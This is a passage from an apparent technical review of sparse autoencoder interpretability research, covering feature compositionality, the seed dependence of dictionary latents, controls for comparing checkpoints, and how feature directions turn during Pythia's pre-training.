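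If a network had a fixed set of basic directions, a dictionary of the right size should learn them, and the curve of error against dictionary size might show a visible break at that point. Smith knew of no evidence for such a break, even in toy models, and the gradual decline that Leask and colleagues measured doesn't have one either. This is a good argument against trying to find the set by increasing the dictionary's size, but a weaker argument that no such set exists. A network has a limited number of weights, so it can't keep a separate direction for every text, as an ever larger dictionary could.

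Smith also argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary. In small language models, Smith found latents that seemed to mark nouns as singular or plural in the circuits for certain sentences, but looked more specific when judged by the texts that activated them most. Labels based on those texts would misdescribe the latents' role in the circuits, and collecting more labels this way would not correct the error.

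Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, keep the word "atomic" but make it relative to an explanation. They call a unit atomic if it is credited directly in the explanation and not broken down further. Einstein is an atom in an explanation of which people a model recognises, but not in one of how it recognises scientists. Ideally, each unit would match one concept, but this requires a dictionary with as many latents as there are concepts at the chosen level of detail. With too few latents, some concepts are missing or share a latent, and with too many, some latents are never active or duplicate others. Nobody has the list of concepts for a real language model, and Zhang and Wang accept that meeting their criteria would still not show what the later layers use.

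### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

All of this assumes that one well-chosen dictionary could list the network's features. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes an imaginary model for which this is false. The model has directions for 1,000 animals, all within a 50-dimensional space spanned by 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal may be a problem for people with allergies. The model also uses the same size direction for houses and economies.

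Two attributes are enough to show the difficulty. Let size be (1, 0) and furriness (0, 1), and let the direction for "bear" be (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads the bear direction gets 1, one that reads size gets 0.8 and one that reads furriness gets 0.6, and all three readings are correct. But if we use them as strengths in a single sum, we get

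1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2),

which is twice the activation. Halving all the strengths repairs the sum, but then none of them is the number that a circuit reads.

Any choice of dictionary therefore makes some circuits look complicated. If the dictionary contains only animals, a circuit that reads size has a small connection to each of 1,000 latents. If it contains only attributes, a circuit that looks up a fact about cats has 50 connections. If it contains both, each at half strength, every circuit is connected to both kinds. Each feature in the example still has one direction and can be read with a dot product, but the features' strengths don't add up to the activation, as a dictionary assumes they do.

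A commenter objected that this model has no real elephant direction. If "elephant" is only a sum of the attributes elephants usually have, the model can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes. It couldn't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink, trunkless elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. A true elephant direction would be a label that stays the same whatever the attributes are. On this view, the attributes are the basic units, and a good dictionary should list only them.

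Bushnaq replied that the model can add "tiny" to "elephant" and circuits can still read both. With 50 dimensions, the interference between two such directions is about 1/√50, or 0.14. The model can't add many attributes at once, but this is also true of random directions in the same space. Calling the attributes the base units doesn't make the elephant circuit easier to understand. Every direction is also a sum of neurons, so one could just as well call those the base units. Researchers gave up on neurons because the resulting explanations were unreadable.

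For a feature to be basic, the commenter requires that it can vary independently of the others, and Bushnaq requires that some circuit reads it. The elephant direction meets only Bushnaq's requirement. But the commenter's point matters for Einstein, because Max Planck was also a famous German scientist. If the model represented both physicists as exactly s + g + f, later layers could not produce different facts about each. Their representations must therefore differ, perhaps in other attributes such as the capital E, or perhaps in a component specific to Einstein within the 45% of the direction that the meta-latents leave unexplained. If that component exists, a dictionary could list it beside the attributes without counting anything twice.

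Bushnaq's example is invented, and any estimate of how often real models work this way is a guess. Bushnaq expects it to be common, because a language model contains many circuits and there is little reason for them to share one set of directions. The proposed remedy is to split the model's weights into simple circuits and treat the directions that these circuits read and write as the features. In the example, this would find directions for both the animals and the attributes.

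### What the later layers would have to show

A sum can still be a useful concept. A person can name and label "is about Einstein" whatever its direction is made of. For finding texts about Einstein, one latent is more useful than four that are also active on other scientists and other Germans. The composition matters more for steering. If the column is (s + g + f)/√3, adding three units of it also adds 1.73 units of "German", which may change parts of the answer that have nothing to do with physics.

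The claim that the network itself processes Einstein as a unit needs evidence from the later layers. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) come close to providing it in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed the contributions of random subsets of them and ran the rest of the model. They then measured how much of the variation in the model's behaviour the summed effects of single latents could predict.

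Suppose keeping either one of two latents raises a score by 1, but keeping both raises it by 3. The scores for keeping neither, only the first, only the second, and both are then 0, 1, 1 and 3. The best prediction that adds a separate effect for each latent leaves about 5% of the variance in these scores unexplained, because keeping both raises the score by more than the sum of the two separate increases. If the later layers were linear, this kind of prediction would explain all the variance for any choice of directions.

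Ma and colleagues compared the latents with random rotations, which replace the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures that span the same subspace and have the same sum. In all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours, the effects of the latents were closer to additive than those of the mixtures. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, adding the separate effects typically left 2% of the variation unexplained for the latents and 12% for the mixtures. So the latents fit the later layers better than arbitrary directions in the same subspace. But they are still not independent, since allowing for interactions between pairs improved the predictions in all 18 cases. When Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%.

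But a random mixture of 16 latents is a much weaker rival for the Einstein latent than "scientist", "German" and "famous" are. A direct test would add these three directions to a neutral activation in all eight combinations and measure the score F that the model gives to an answer specific to Einstein, such as "relativity". The quantity of interest is

F(s, g, f) − F(s, g) − F(s, f) − F(g, f) + F(s) + F(g) + F(f) − F(nothing).

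This quantity is 0 if the parts only contribute separately or in pairs. If a neuron computes ReLU((s + g + f) · h − 2), it outputs 0 for any two parts and 1 for all three, so the quantity is positive when that neuron raises the score. Any non-linear network will give a nonzero value, so one would have to compare the result with combinations that describe no particular person, such as a famous Norwegian baker. One would also have to add only the unexplained remainder of the Einstein direction. If that produces "relativity", Einstein has a label and the three attributes do not identify him.

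A positive result would show that the network responds to the combination, but the network might still use the parts separately. A neuron that reads the sum computes the same thing as one that reads s, g and f and adds them, and other neurons may still read "German" alone. Leask and colleagues measured how well the parts rebuild the Einstein direction. They did not measure how later layers respond to the parts, so it is still unknown whether GPT-2 small uses this direction as a unit.

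## One network, two dictionaries: how far features depend on the dictionary's own training

The latent for Albert Einstein came from a single dictionary, and a dictionary's training starts from random numbers. With different random numbers, the dictionary might have had no such latent, or one with a different direction. If two dictionaries for the same finished network differ, then a difference between dictionaries for an early and a late copy of the network may come entirely from the dictionaries' training, not from changes in the network's features as it trained.

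### Two dictionaries for one layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that determined their initial weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latents A and B are in one dictionary, and X and Y are in the other. A has a cosine of 0.9 with X and 0.7 with Y, while B has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Both A and B are closest to X, but the algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, because 0.7 + 0.8 is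 more than 0.9 + 0.1.

They paired the latents once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same share, so the pairing method doesn't explain the disagreement.

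Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share had fallen slowly as they added dictionaries, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

### How the share depends on the dictionary

Dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents when they had more latents or more active latents per token, and a larger fraction when they trained for longer. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK dictionaries, which keep the k largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero. Dictionaries with the older penalty on the sum of the strengths shared a larger fraction than TopK dictionaries did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that dictionaries shared over 90% of their latents, but those studies used smaller dictionaries with the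 older penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data but different seeds. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that latent's column. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The table compares kinds of dictionary with 16,384 latents each. JumpReLU dictionaries learn a separate threshold for each latent, and hierarchical TopK dictionaries are trained to work with several values of k at once.

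| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents in at most 5% of other runs | Latents in at least 95% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, the most reproducible dictionaries reconstructed the activations least accurately. The shares are approximate. A second comparison in the same paper, across models and layers, gives 8.0% and 44.7% for the same TopK setting.

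In that second comparison, the effect of dictionary size also varied between models. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the share of rarely recurring latents from 6.2% to 46.8% in one layer of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 8.0% to 5.1% in GPT-2. So a researcher can't measure seed dependence in one study and subtract the same figure in another.

### Noise or chance finds

An unmatched latent could be noise, or it could be a real feature that one run found and the other missed. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the latents and tested the descriptions on further text. One unmatched latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it and was active on short groups of characters inside longer words.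 Unmatched latents scored lower on average than matched ones, but many scored well.

They also tended to be active less often, although there were many exceptions. If dictionaries have trouble finding rare features, this would be consistent with these features having been found by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well dictionaries recover features using synthetic activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency. Four kinds of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

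But dictionaries can also learn directions that are not features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A closely related kind of dictionary recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance, so its latents can't have been real features that it happened to find.

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that rarely recurring latents mostly respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for latents that almost always recur. For the word "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. The researchers also removed random sets of latents from the reconstruction, taking out four times as many of the rarely recurring ones because these are active less than half as often. Removing them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions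 than removing latents that almost always recur. But latents that respond to spelling are not necessarily noise, since Chanin and colleagues showed that a model uses the feature "starts with S".

### Different columns for the same activations

There is a third possibility, which is that both dictionaries describe the same part of the activations but divide it up differently. Let W be the matrix of decoder columns and x the list of strengths, so that the reconstruction is Wx, ignoring the offset. For any invertible matrix B,

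(WB)(B⁻¹x) = Wx,

so the columns WB with the strengths B⁻¹x give the same reconstruction. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the activation (3, 4) with strengths 3 and 4. If we turn both columns by 53 degrees, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the strengths become 5 and 0.

The reconstruction error is zero with either pair of columns, but the penalty is 7λ for the first pair and 5λ for the second. For the activation (3, 0), the first pair has the lower penalty, at 3λ. The second needs strengths of 1.8 and −2.4, which give a penalty of 4.2λ. (A ReLU encoder can't produce a negative strength, so a real dictionary would need another latent pointing the opposite way.) Which pair gives the lower training loss therefore depends on which activations are common.

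Yao and colleagues state that such a penalty leaves only reorderings and sign changes of the latents, but also that sparsity generally doesn't remove the ambiguity. Both can be true because the first statement is about changes that preserve the penalty for every possible list of strengths, and very different dictionaries can still have the same average penalty on one particular set of activations. If the activations are spread evenly over all directions in the plane, both pairs of columns have the same average penalty, as does any other perpendicular pair. In four dimensions, one can choose the second set of columns so that each has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each column of the first, and then no latent would count as shared. Even when no two dictionaries have equal penalties, training may stop at different local optima, which are solutions better than anything nearby. Paulo and Belrose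 attribute the seed dependence to these optima.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 made-up features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane better than chance. The same problem could occur in a real model with the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found, where many latents point in different directions within one plane.

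In GPT-2, the rarely recurring columns also spread less widely through the space than an equal number of columns that almost always recur. By this measure, their effective number of dimensions was about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620. The main directions of the space they occupied in one run fitted the rarely recurring columns of other runs well. This is evidence that these columns aren't pure noise. But 450 dimensions is still a large space, and the researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

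### Latents in a network that has learned nothing

A good description doesn't show that a latent reflects something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In one copy, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they randomised everything except the trained word vectors. A third was the model before its first training step. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, then judged from the description alone whether the latent was active on tokens marked in a text.

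For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

One possible reason is that a random network preserves structure already present in the text. If an activation is a sum of a few features, h = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix A gives (AD)z, in which the features have new directions but the same strengths. A latent for the token "Monday" can therefore have an accurate description in a network that has learned nothing about Mondays. The latents of the randomised models did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the description scores did not reflect this difference.

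Earlier results had been more favourable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues used them to distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer difference in their smallest models, and they argue that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare. They claim only that high average scores can't prove that dictionaries find more in trained models than in random ones.

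Recurrence across seeds may be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents recurred across seeds, although many had high description scores. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests that checking recurrence can reveal a problem that description scores miss.

Even on a trained network, a dictionary can score well when its directions depend heavily on their random start. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with parts fixed at random values, or with each column kept within 37 degrees of its random starting direction. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary ones.

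### Making dictionaries more reproducible

More training data helps dictionaries agree, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on fewer tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one kind of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of the latents matched the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at the smaller amounts.

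Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. The tie between the two pairs of columns violates the second assumption, and would remain however much data were added. In GPT-2, the share of rarely recurring latents levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

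Another remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the columns of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained a dictionary made from them. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of its columns moved towards less reproducible directions during the brief training, so those directions seem to help reconstruction. The method requires training several dictionaries to produce one.

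Gerasimov and colleagues review other proposals, such as tying the columns to typical data points or training the latents in a fixed order of importance. They couldn't get competitive reconstructions on text with the first, which was developed for vision models.

### The control for comparing checkpoints

Suppose one dictionary is trained on an early checkpoint and another on a late one, and they share 30% of their latents. If two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint share only 42%, then 30% is about 71% of the overlap expected from an unchanged network. The 30% overlap therefore doesn't mean that the network replaced 70% of its features.

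The control is therefore to train dictionaries at each of the two checkpoints with the same data, size and sparsity but different seeds, and to compare those from the same checkpoint in the same way. Both checkpoints need this control because few latents recur in a random network, so dictionaries for an early checkpoint may be less reproducible than those for a late one.

Different seeds can make a network appear to have changed when it hasn't, but using the same seed for both checkpoints' dictionaries could hide a real change. If columns stay near their starting directions, two dictionaries can resemble each other because they started in the same place. Paulo and Belrose learned that all of Google DeepMind's published dictionaries for Gemma 2 had started from the same seed, and they think this probably helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers.

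With several runs per checkpoint, one can also test single latents. If a latent recurs in 95% of runs at the early checkpoint and nothing has changed by the late one, the probability that three independent late dictionaries all miss it is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Roughly 8,500 latents recur this reliably in the TopK dictionary in the table, so chance would produce about one such case. A recurring latent's direction also varies between seeds, which limits how small a rotation between checkpoints one can detect. A cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7 allows two "shared" directions to be about 45 degrees apart.

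Mean differences have no random start, so it is enough to repeat the estimate with different texts, as Henry did by splitting the texts in half. Another way to avoid matching latents is to fit one dictionary with shared latents to all checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* to follow features through pre-training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) later chose it in *Learning to Read Out* because of the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose had found. However, the joint dictionary also starts from random numbers, and a second one with another seed might divide the same activations differently.

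## Pythia's pre-training: how far feature directions turn

Researchers need copies of a network from many points in its training, called checkpoints, to find out whether a feature keeps its direction. Most developers publish only the last checkpoint, but Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, has 154 public checkpoints for each model. These are the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step up to the last, step 143,000. Each step trains the model on about 2 million tokens.

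Two dictionaries trained on the same finished network can share fewer than half of their latents, so researchers who compare checkpoints need a rule for matching latents across them. They can start training each dictionary from the previous checkpoint's dictionary, use one shared set of latents for all checkpoints, or match latents that respond to the same texts. Each rule can make a feature's direction or firing pattern look more constant than it is.

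### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

Xu and colleagues trained a dictionary for each checkpoint, starting each one after the first from the weights of the previous dictionary, a method they call SAE-Track. For their main results, they used the residual stream before layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They trained the first dictionary on the untrained network, starting from random weights and using 300 million tokens. They trained the second on only 5 million tokens and each later one on 5 to 15 million. Latent 500 in each dictionary started from the weights of latent 500 in the one before, and they treat the whole series as one feature.

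They justify this with a continuity argument. Let η be the learning rate and G the largest possible length of the gradient. One step of gradient descent then moves the weights by at most ηG. Suppose also that moving the weights by a distance r moves an activation by at most Lr, for some fixed number L. Then one training step moves the activation by at most

‖h_new − h_old‖ ≤ ηLG,

which is small if the learning rate is small. But this bound covers a single step, and most neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If each step moves an activation of length 1 by up to 0.002, then 1,000 steps can move it by 2, which is enough to reverse it. The argument makes it reasonable to start from the previous dictionary, but doesn't guarantee that a latent will still stand for the same feature afterwards. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may deviate from the assumptions.

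They distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to different tokens with related meanings, such as "authentication" and "getRole()". The untrained network already has token-level features, as Heap and colleagues' experiments on random networks suggest. Its other latents respond to texts with nothing obvious in common. Concept-level features begin to form in a second phase, which they illustrate with checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 11,000. In the last phase, both kinds stabilize.

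A random sample of 256 latents showed three patterns, called maintaining, shifting and grouping. A maintaining latent responds to the same token throughout training. A shifting latent moves from one token to another, or to a broader concept. A grouping latent responds to unrelated texts at first and later to one token or concept. Even a latent that keeps its token can change. One latent responded at first to "firm" in both "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the end, its strongest examples were all about companies, such as "prestigious law firm", so the label "the word *firm*" fits the late latent less well than the early one.

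Shifting is hard to interpret because dictionaries trained on identical activations can still differ. When a latent moves from one token to another, the network may have lost a feature, or the latent may have moved only because the dictionary fits the activations better that way.

To measure how features form without relying on labels, the researchers took the 25 tokens, each in its context, on which a latent was most active at the final checkpoint. At every checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the network's activations for these tokens and subtracted the average for random tokens. If the 25 activations have an average similarity of 0.6 and random ones 0.2, the feature's score is 0.4. The score doesn't use the dictionaries for the earlier checkpoints. Token-level features scored high from the start, while concept-level features started lower and mostly rose smoothly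 before levelling off. We would expect some rise because the researchers chose the tokens using the latent's activity at the final checkpoint, but this choice doesn't determine whether the rise is smooth or sudden.

### Directions that move after the label has settled

Xu and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder column during training with its column at the final checkpoint. The cosine similarities were mostly low early in training, rose quickly in the middle phase and then levelled off close to 1. They call a feature "formed" once its meaning stays the same until the end of training. The columns of formed features kept turning until late in training, including those of features that had responded to the same token since before training began.

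Each dictionary starts from the previous one and gets only brief further training, so its columns can easily stay near where they were. This makes the movement that did appear more credible. The evidence that meanings stay constant is less convincing, because every latent begins each round of training already tuned to its old texts.

The two measures also differ in sensitivity. A label based on the 25 strongest examples can stay the same while weaker examples change, but cosine similarity reflects any change in the column's direction. Because the label is the coarser measure, it will usually seem to settle first.

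Some of the movement may come from the dictionaries, because each round trains them on millions more tokens. One could measure this by training a dictionary further on an unchanged checkpoint and seeing how far its columns move.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether features from early checkpoints fill up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. They began with a dictionary for the final checkpoint and worked backwards. Features formed and directions aligned in much the same way, so the order in which the dictionaries were trained doesn't explain the results. But each dictionary still started from the one for the neighbouring checkpoint, so this check has the same bias towards continuity.

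### One set of strengths for 32 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues avoid the chain of dictionaries by training a crosscoder, which reads the activations of all the checkpoints at once and gives each latent a separate decoder column for every checkpoint. Let h_t be the activation at checkpoint t for some token. The crosscoder computes

z = σ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + E₃₂h₃₂ + p)

ĥ_t = D_t z + q_t

loss = Σ_t ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(zᵢ‖d_{i,t}‖)

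The function σ sets weak values to zero. E_t and D_t are the encoder and decoder matrices for checkpoint t, and d_{i,t} is the column of D_t for latent i. The offsets are p and q_t. The penalty Ω rises from zero and levels off for large values, so it roughly counts the active latents.

The columns don't have a fixed length here. Suppose there are only two checkpoints, and a feature is absent at the early one, where the activation is (0, 0), but gives the activation (3, 0) at the late one. A latent with strength 3 can rebuild both activations perfectly if its early column is (0, 0) and its late column is (1, 0). A longer early column would add to both the error and the penalty. Ge and colleagues therefore treat a column's length as a sign of how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

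If the feature is present at both checkpoints but its activation changes from (3, 0) to (0, 3), the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild both activations with the same strength of 3. The loss has no term comparing the columns' directions, so it does not penalise a turn of 90 degrees. At the start of the crosscoder's training, a latent's columns are identical at all checkpoints, which if anything favours small turns.

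A latent's meaning can change much less in the crosscoder, because the strengths z are the same at every checkpoint. In the version that Ge and colleagues used, a latent is active at a checkpoint only if its strength times the length of its column there exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a column of length 1 needs a strength above 0.1, and a column of length 0.2 needs a strength above 0.5. A latent can therefore respond to fewer texts at some checkpoints than at others, but it can't switch to different texts. To describe the change in the latent for "firm", a crosscoder would need at least two latents, such as one for companies that persists and one for the other sense that disappears. That each latent keeps the same meaning is therefore largely an assumption of the method.

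Ge and colleagues used layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, at all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768. At each checkpoint, the crosscoders explained about as much variance as separate dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents, so sharing the strengths did little to reduce accuracy.

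They also tested whether column length is a good sign that a feature is present at a checkpoint. For each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict from its activations alone whether a latent was active. The probes' errors fell as the columns got longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. So when a latent has a long column at a checkpoint, the information is usually in that checkpoint's own activations, and the crosscoder isn't just carrying it over from a later one.

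### The turn near step 1,000

The crosscoders contain two main groups of features. Initialisation features exist in the untrained network. Their columns shrink suddenly around step 128, recover, and then fade slowly. Emergent features start to form around step 1,000, and their columns reach their greatest length at various later points.

Ge and colleagues compared the directions of each latent's columns at every pair of checkpoints for the emergent features in Pythia-160M. Directions from before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. They then turned more slowly, and the final directions still had a clear similarity to those from just after step 1,000. That similarity is notable because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in absolute value.

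But the measurement covers features that hardly existed before step 1,000. Their columns were short then, and in this crosscoder even an inactive latent has a small column, whose direction may mean nothing. A near-perpendicular turn could therefore be a feature acquiring its first meaningful direction rather than changing from one to another. The slower turning afterwards is better evidence that feature directions drift, because the features are present throughout. The results of Xu and colleagues on features that keep the same token also suggest that an existing feature can change direction.

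He et al. found a related change in the output matrix of Pythia-160M, which holds the vectors that score each possible next word. A dictionary trained on the final version of this matrix rebuilt it well but failed on early versions. Separate dictionaries could rebuild each version but needed many more active latents. The final directions therefore don't describe the early network. This could be because features were missing early on or because their directions later turned.

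Feature directions can also turn without changing the angles between them. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) both turn by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their dot product is still 0.6. If all features turned together like this and the weights in later layers adjusted to match, the network would compute exactly what it did before.

One of the measurements by Ge and colleagues bears on this. For each latent they computed its share of a dimension,

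‖dᵢ‖² / Σ_j (d̂ᵢ · d_j)²,

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1. A latent perpendicular to all others scores 1, while a and b each score 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74, before and after the shared turn. In Pythia-160M, the total over all latents fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% of the available dimensions. So the network did more than rotate a fixed arrangement. The growth of new features could explain this by itself, however, since the score also depends on the lengths of the columns.

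Until about this point, the network seems to learn mostly how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. Its loss during this period came close to the lowest possible for a model that predicts from these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues therefore propose that pre-training has a statistical phase, followed by one in which features form in superposition.

### How long features last

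Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its column is longer than 0.3. Most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, and for an even larger share of training, because most of the checkpoints come from the beginning.

| Feature present | Checkpoints | Share of checkpoints | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start to step 512 | 11 | 34% | 0.4% |
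| From step 1,000 to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| From step 14,000 to the end | 12 | 38% | 90% |

A feature that begins at step 1,000 must be present at nearly all the remaining checkpoints to exceed 60%, and one that begins at step 14,000 can't reach 60% even if it never disappears.

Lifetimes also depend on the size of the crosscoder. Ge and colleagues found three latents that respond to long passages of repeated text, each present during a different period. Larger crosscoders used more latents for such text over training, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one of them. Ge and colleagues regard these latents as one concept split over time, and think small changes in its firing pattern may cause the split. Such splits happened mainly to features that are active very often.

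The loss does little to prevent such splits. Suppose a feature has the same direction and strength z at two checkpoints. If one latent represents it with a column of length 1 at both checkpoints, the penalty is 2Ω(z), ignoring the factor λ. If two latents represent it, one at each checkpoint, with columns of the same length, the penalty is also 2Ω(z). The only advantage of the single latent is that it leaves another latent free for other features, and this matters less in a larger crosscoder. A feature that never changed could therefore look like one that disappeared and another that replaced it.

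Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe this problem in crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training. They also describe a second one, in which the penalty reduces a column to zero although the feature is weakly present. For example, suppose a latent's strength is 1, the true length of its column is c, and the penalty is 0.4 times the column's length ℓ. Training then minimises

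(c − ℓ)² + 0.4ℓ,

which gives ℓ = c − 0.2, or 0 if c is below 0.2. A feature with a true length of 0.5 gets a column of 0.3, and one with a true length of 0.15 seems to be absent.

In their crosscoder with the older penalty, most of the latents that seemed to appear only after chat training had one or both of these problems. A crosscoder that instead limited the number of active latents largely avoided them. How far this applies to the Pythia results is unclear. Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for strong activations, but near zero it grows almost in proportion to the column's length, so it could still hide weak features. Some features may therefore have begun to form before step 1,000 without the crosscoder detecting them.

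### When features start to matter

A feature can be present at a checkpoint without having much effect on the output. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured how much features affect subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after a plural noun. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on two or three checkpoints at a time, using the middle layers of Pythia-1B and two other models of similar size. They identify checkpoints by training tokens. For Pythia, 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens correspond to about steps 64, 512 and 2,000, and training ends at 286 billion tokens.

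For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change

log P(wrong verb) − log P(right verb).

They used gradients for these estimates, which is cheaper than removing every latent in turn. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the sizes at all the checkpoints compared. The shares for four latents in Pythia-1B show how different the patterns can be:

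| Latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word or word part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

These shares don't show whether a latent helps or harms. If removing a latent lowers the preference for the right verb at one checkpoint and raises it by the same amount at another, its share is the same at both.

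To test the estimates, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important latents one by one and compared the actual effects at pairs of checkpoints. When they tested Pythia on one kind of sentence, using the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the actual ratio of effects had a correlation of 0.93 with the estimated shares but only 0.32 with the relative lengths of the columns. In most other comparisons, column length correlated much more strongly with the actual ratio, and in a few from OLMo, another open model, its correlation was slightly higher than that of the estimates. So a long column often goes with a large effect on the output, but not reliably.

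Pythia-1B's accuracy on these sentences rose from chance to over 90% between steps 64 and 2,000, a period that includes the turn Ge and colleagues found in Pythia-160M. Accuracy then stayed about the same, but the latents it depended on kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important latents responded to particular word parts, while later ones more often responded to a grammatical category. A constant test score therefore doesn't show that the network still uses the same features.

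### Matching features by the texts they respond to

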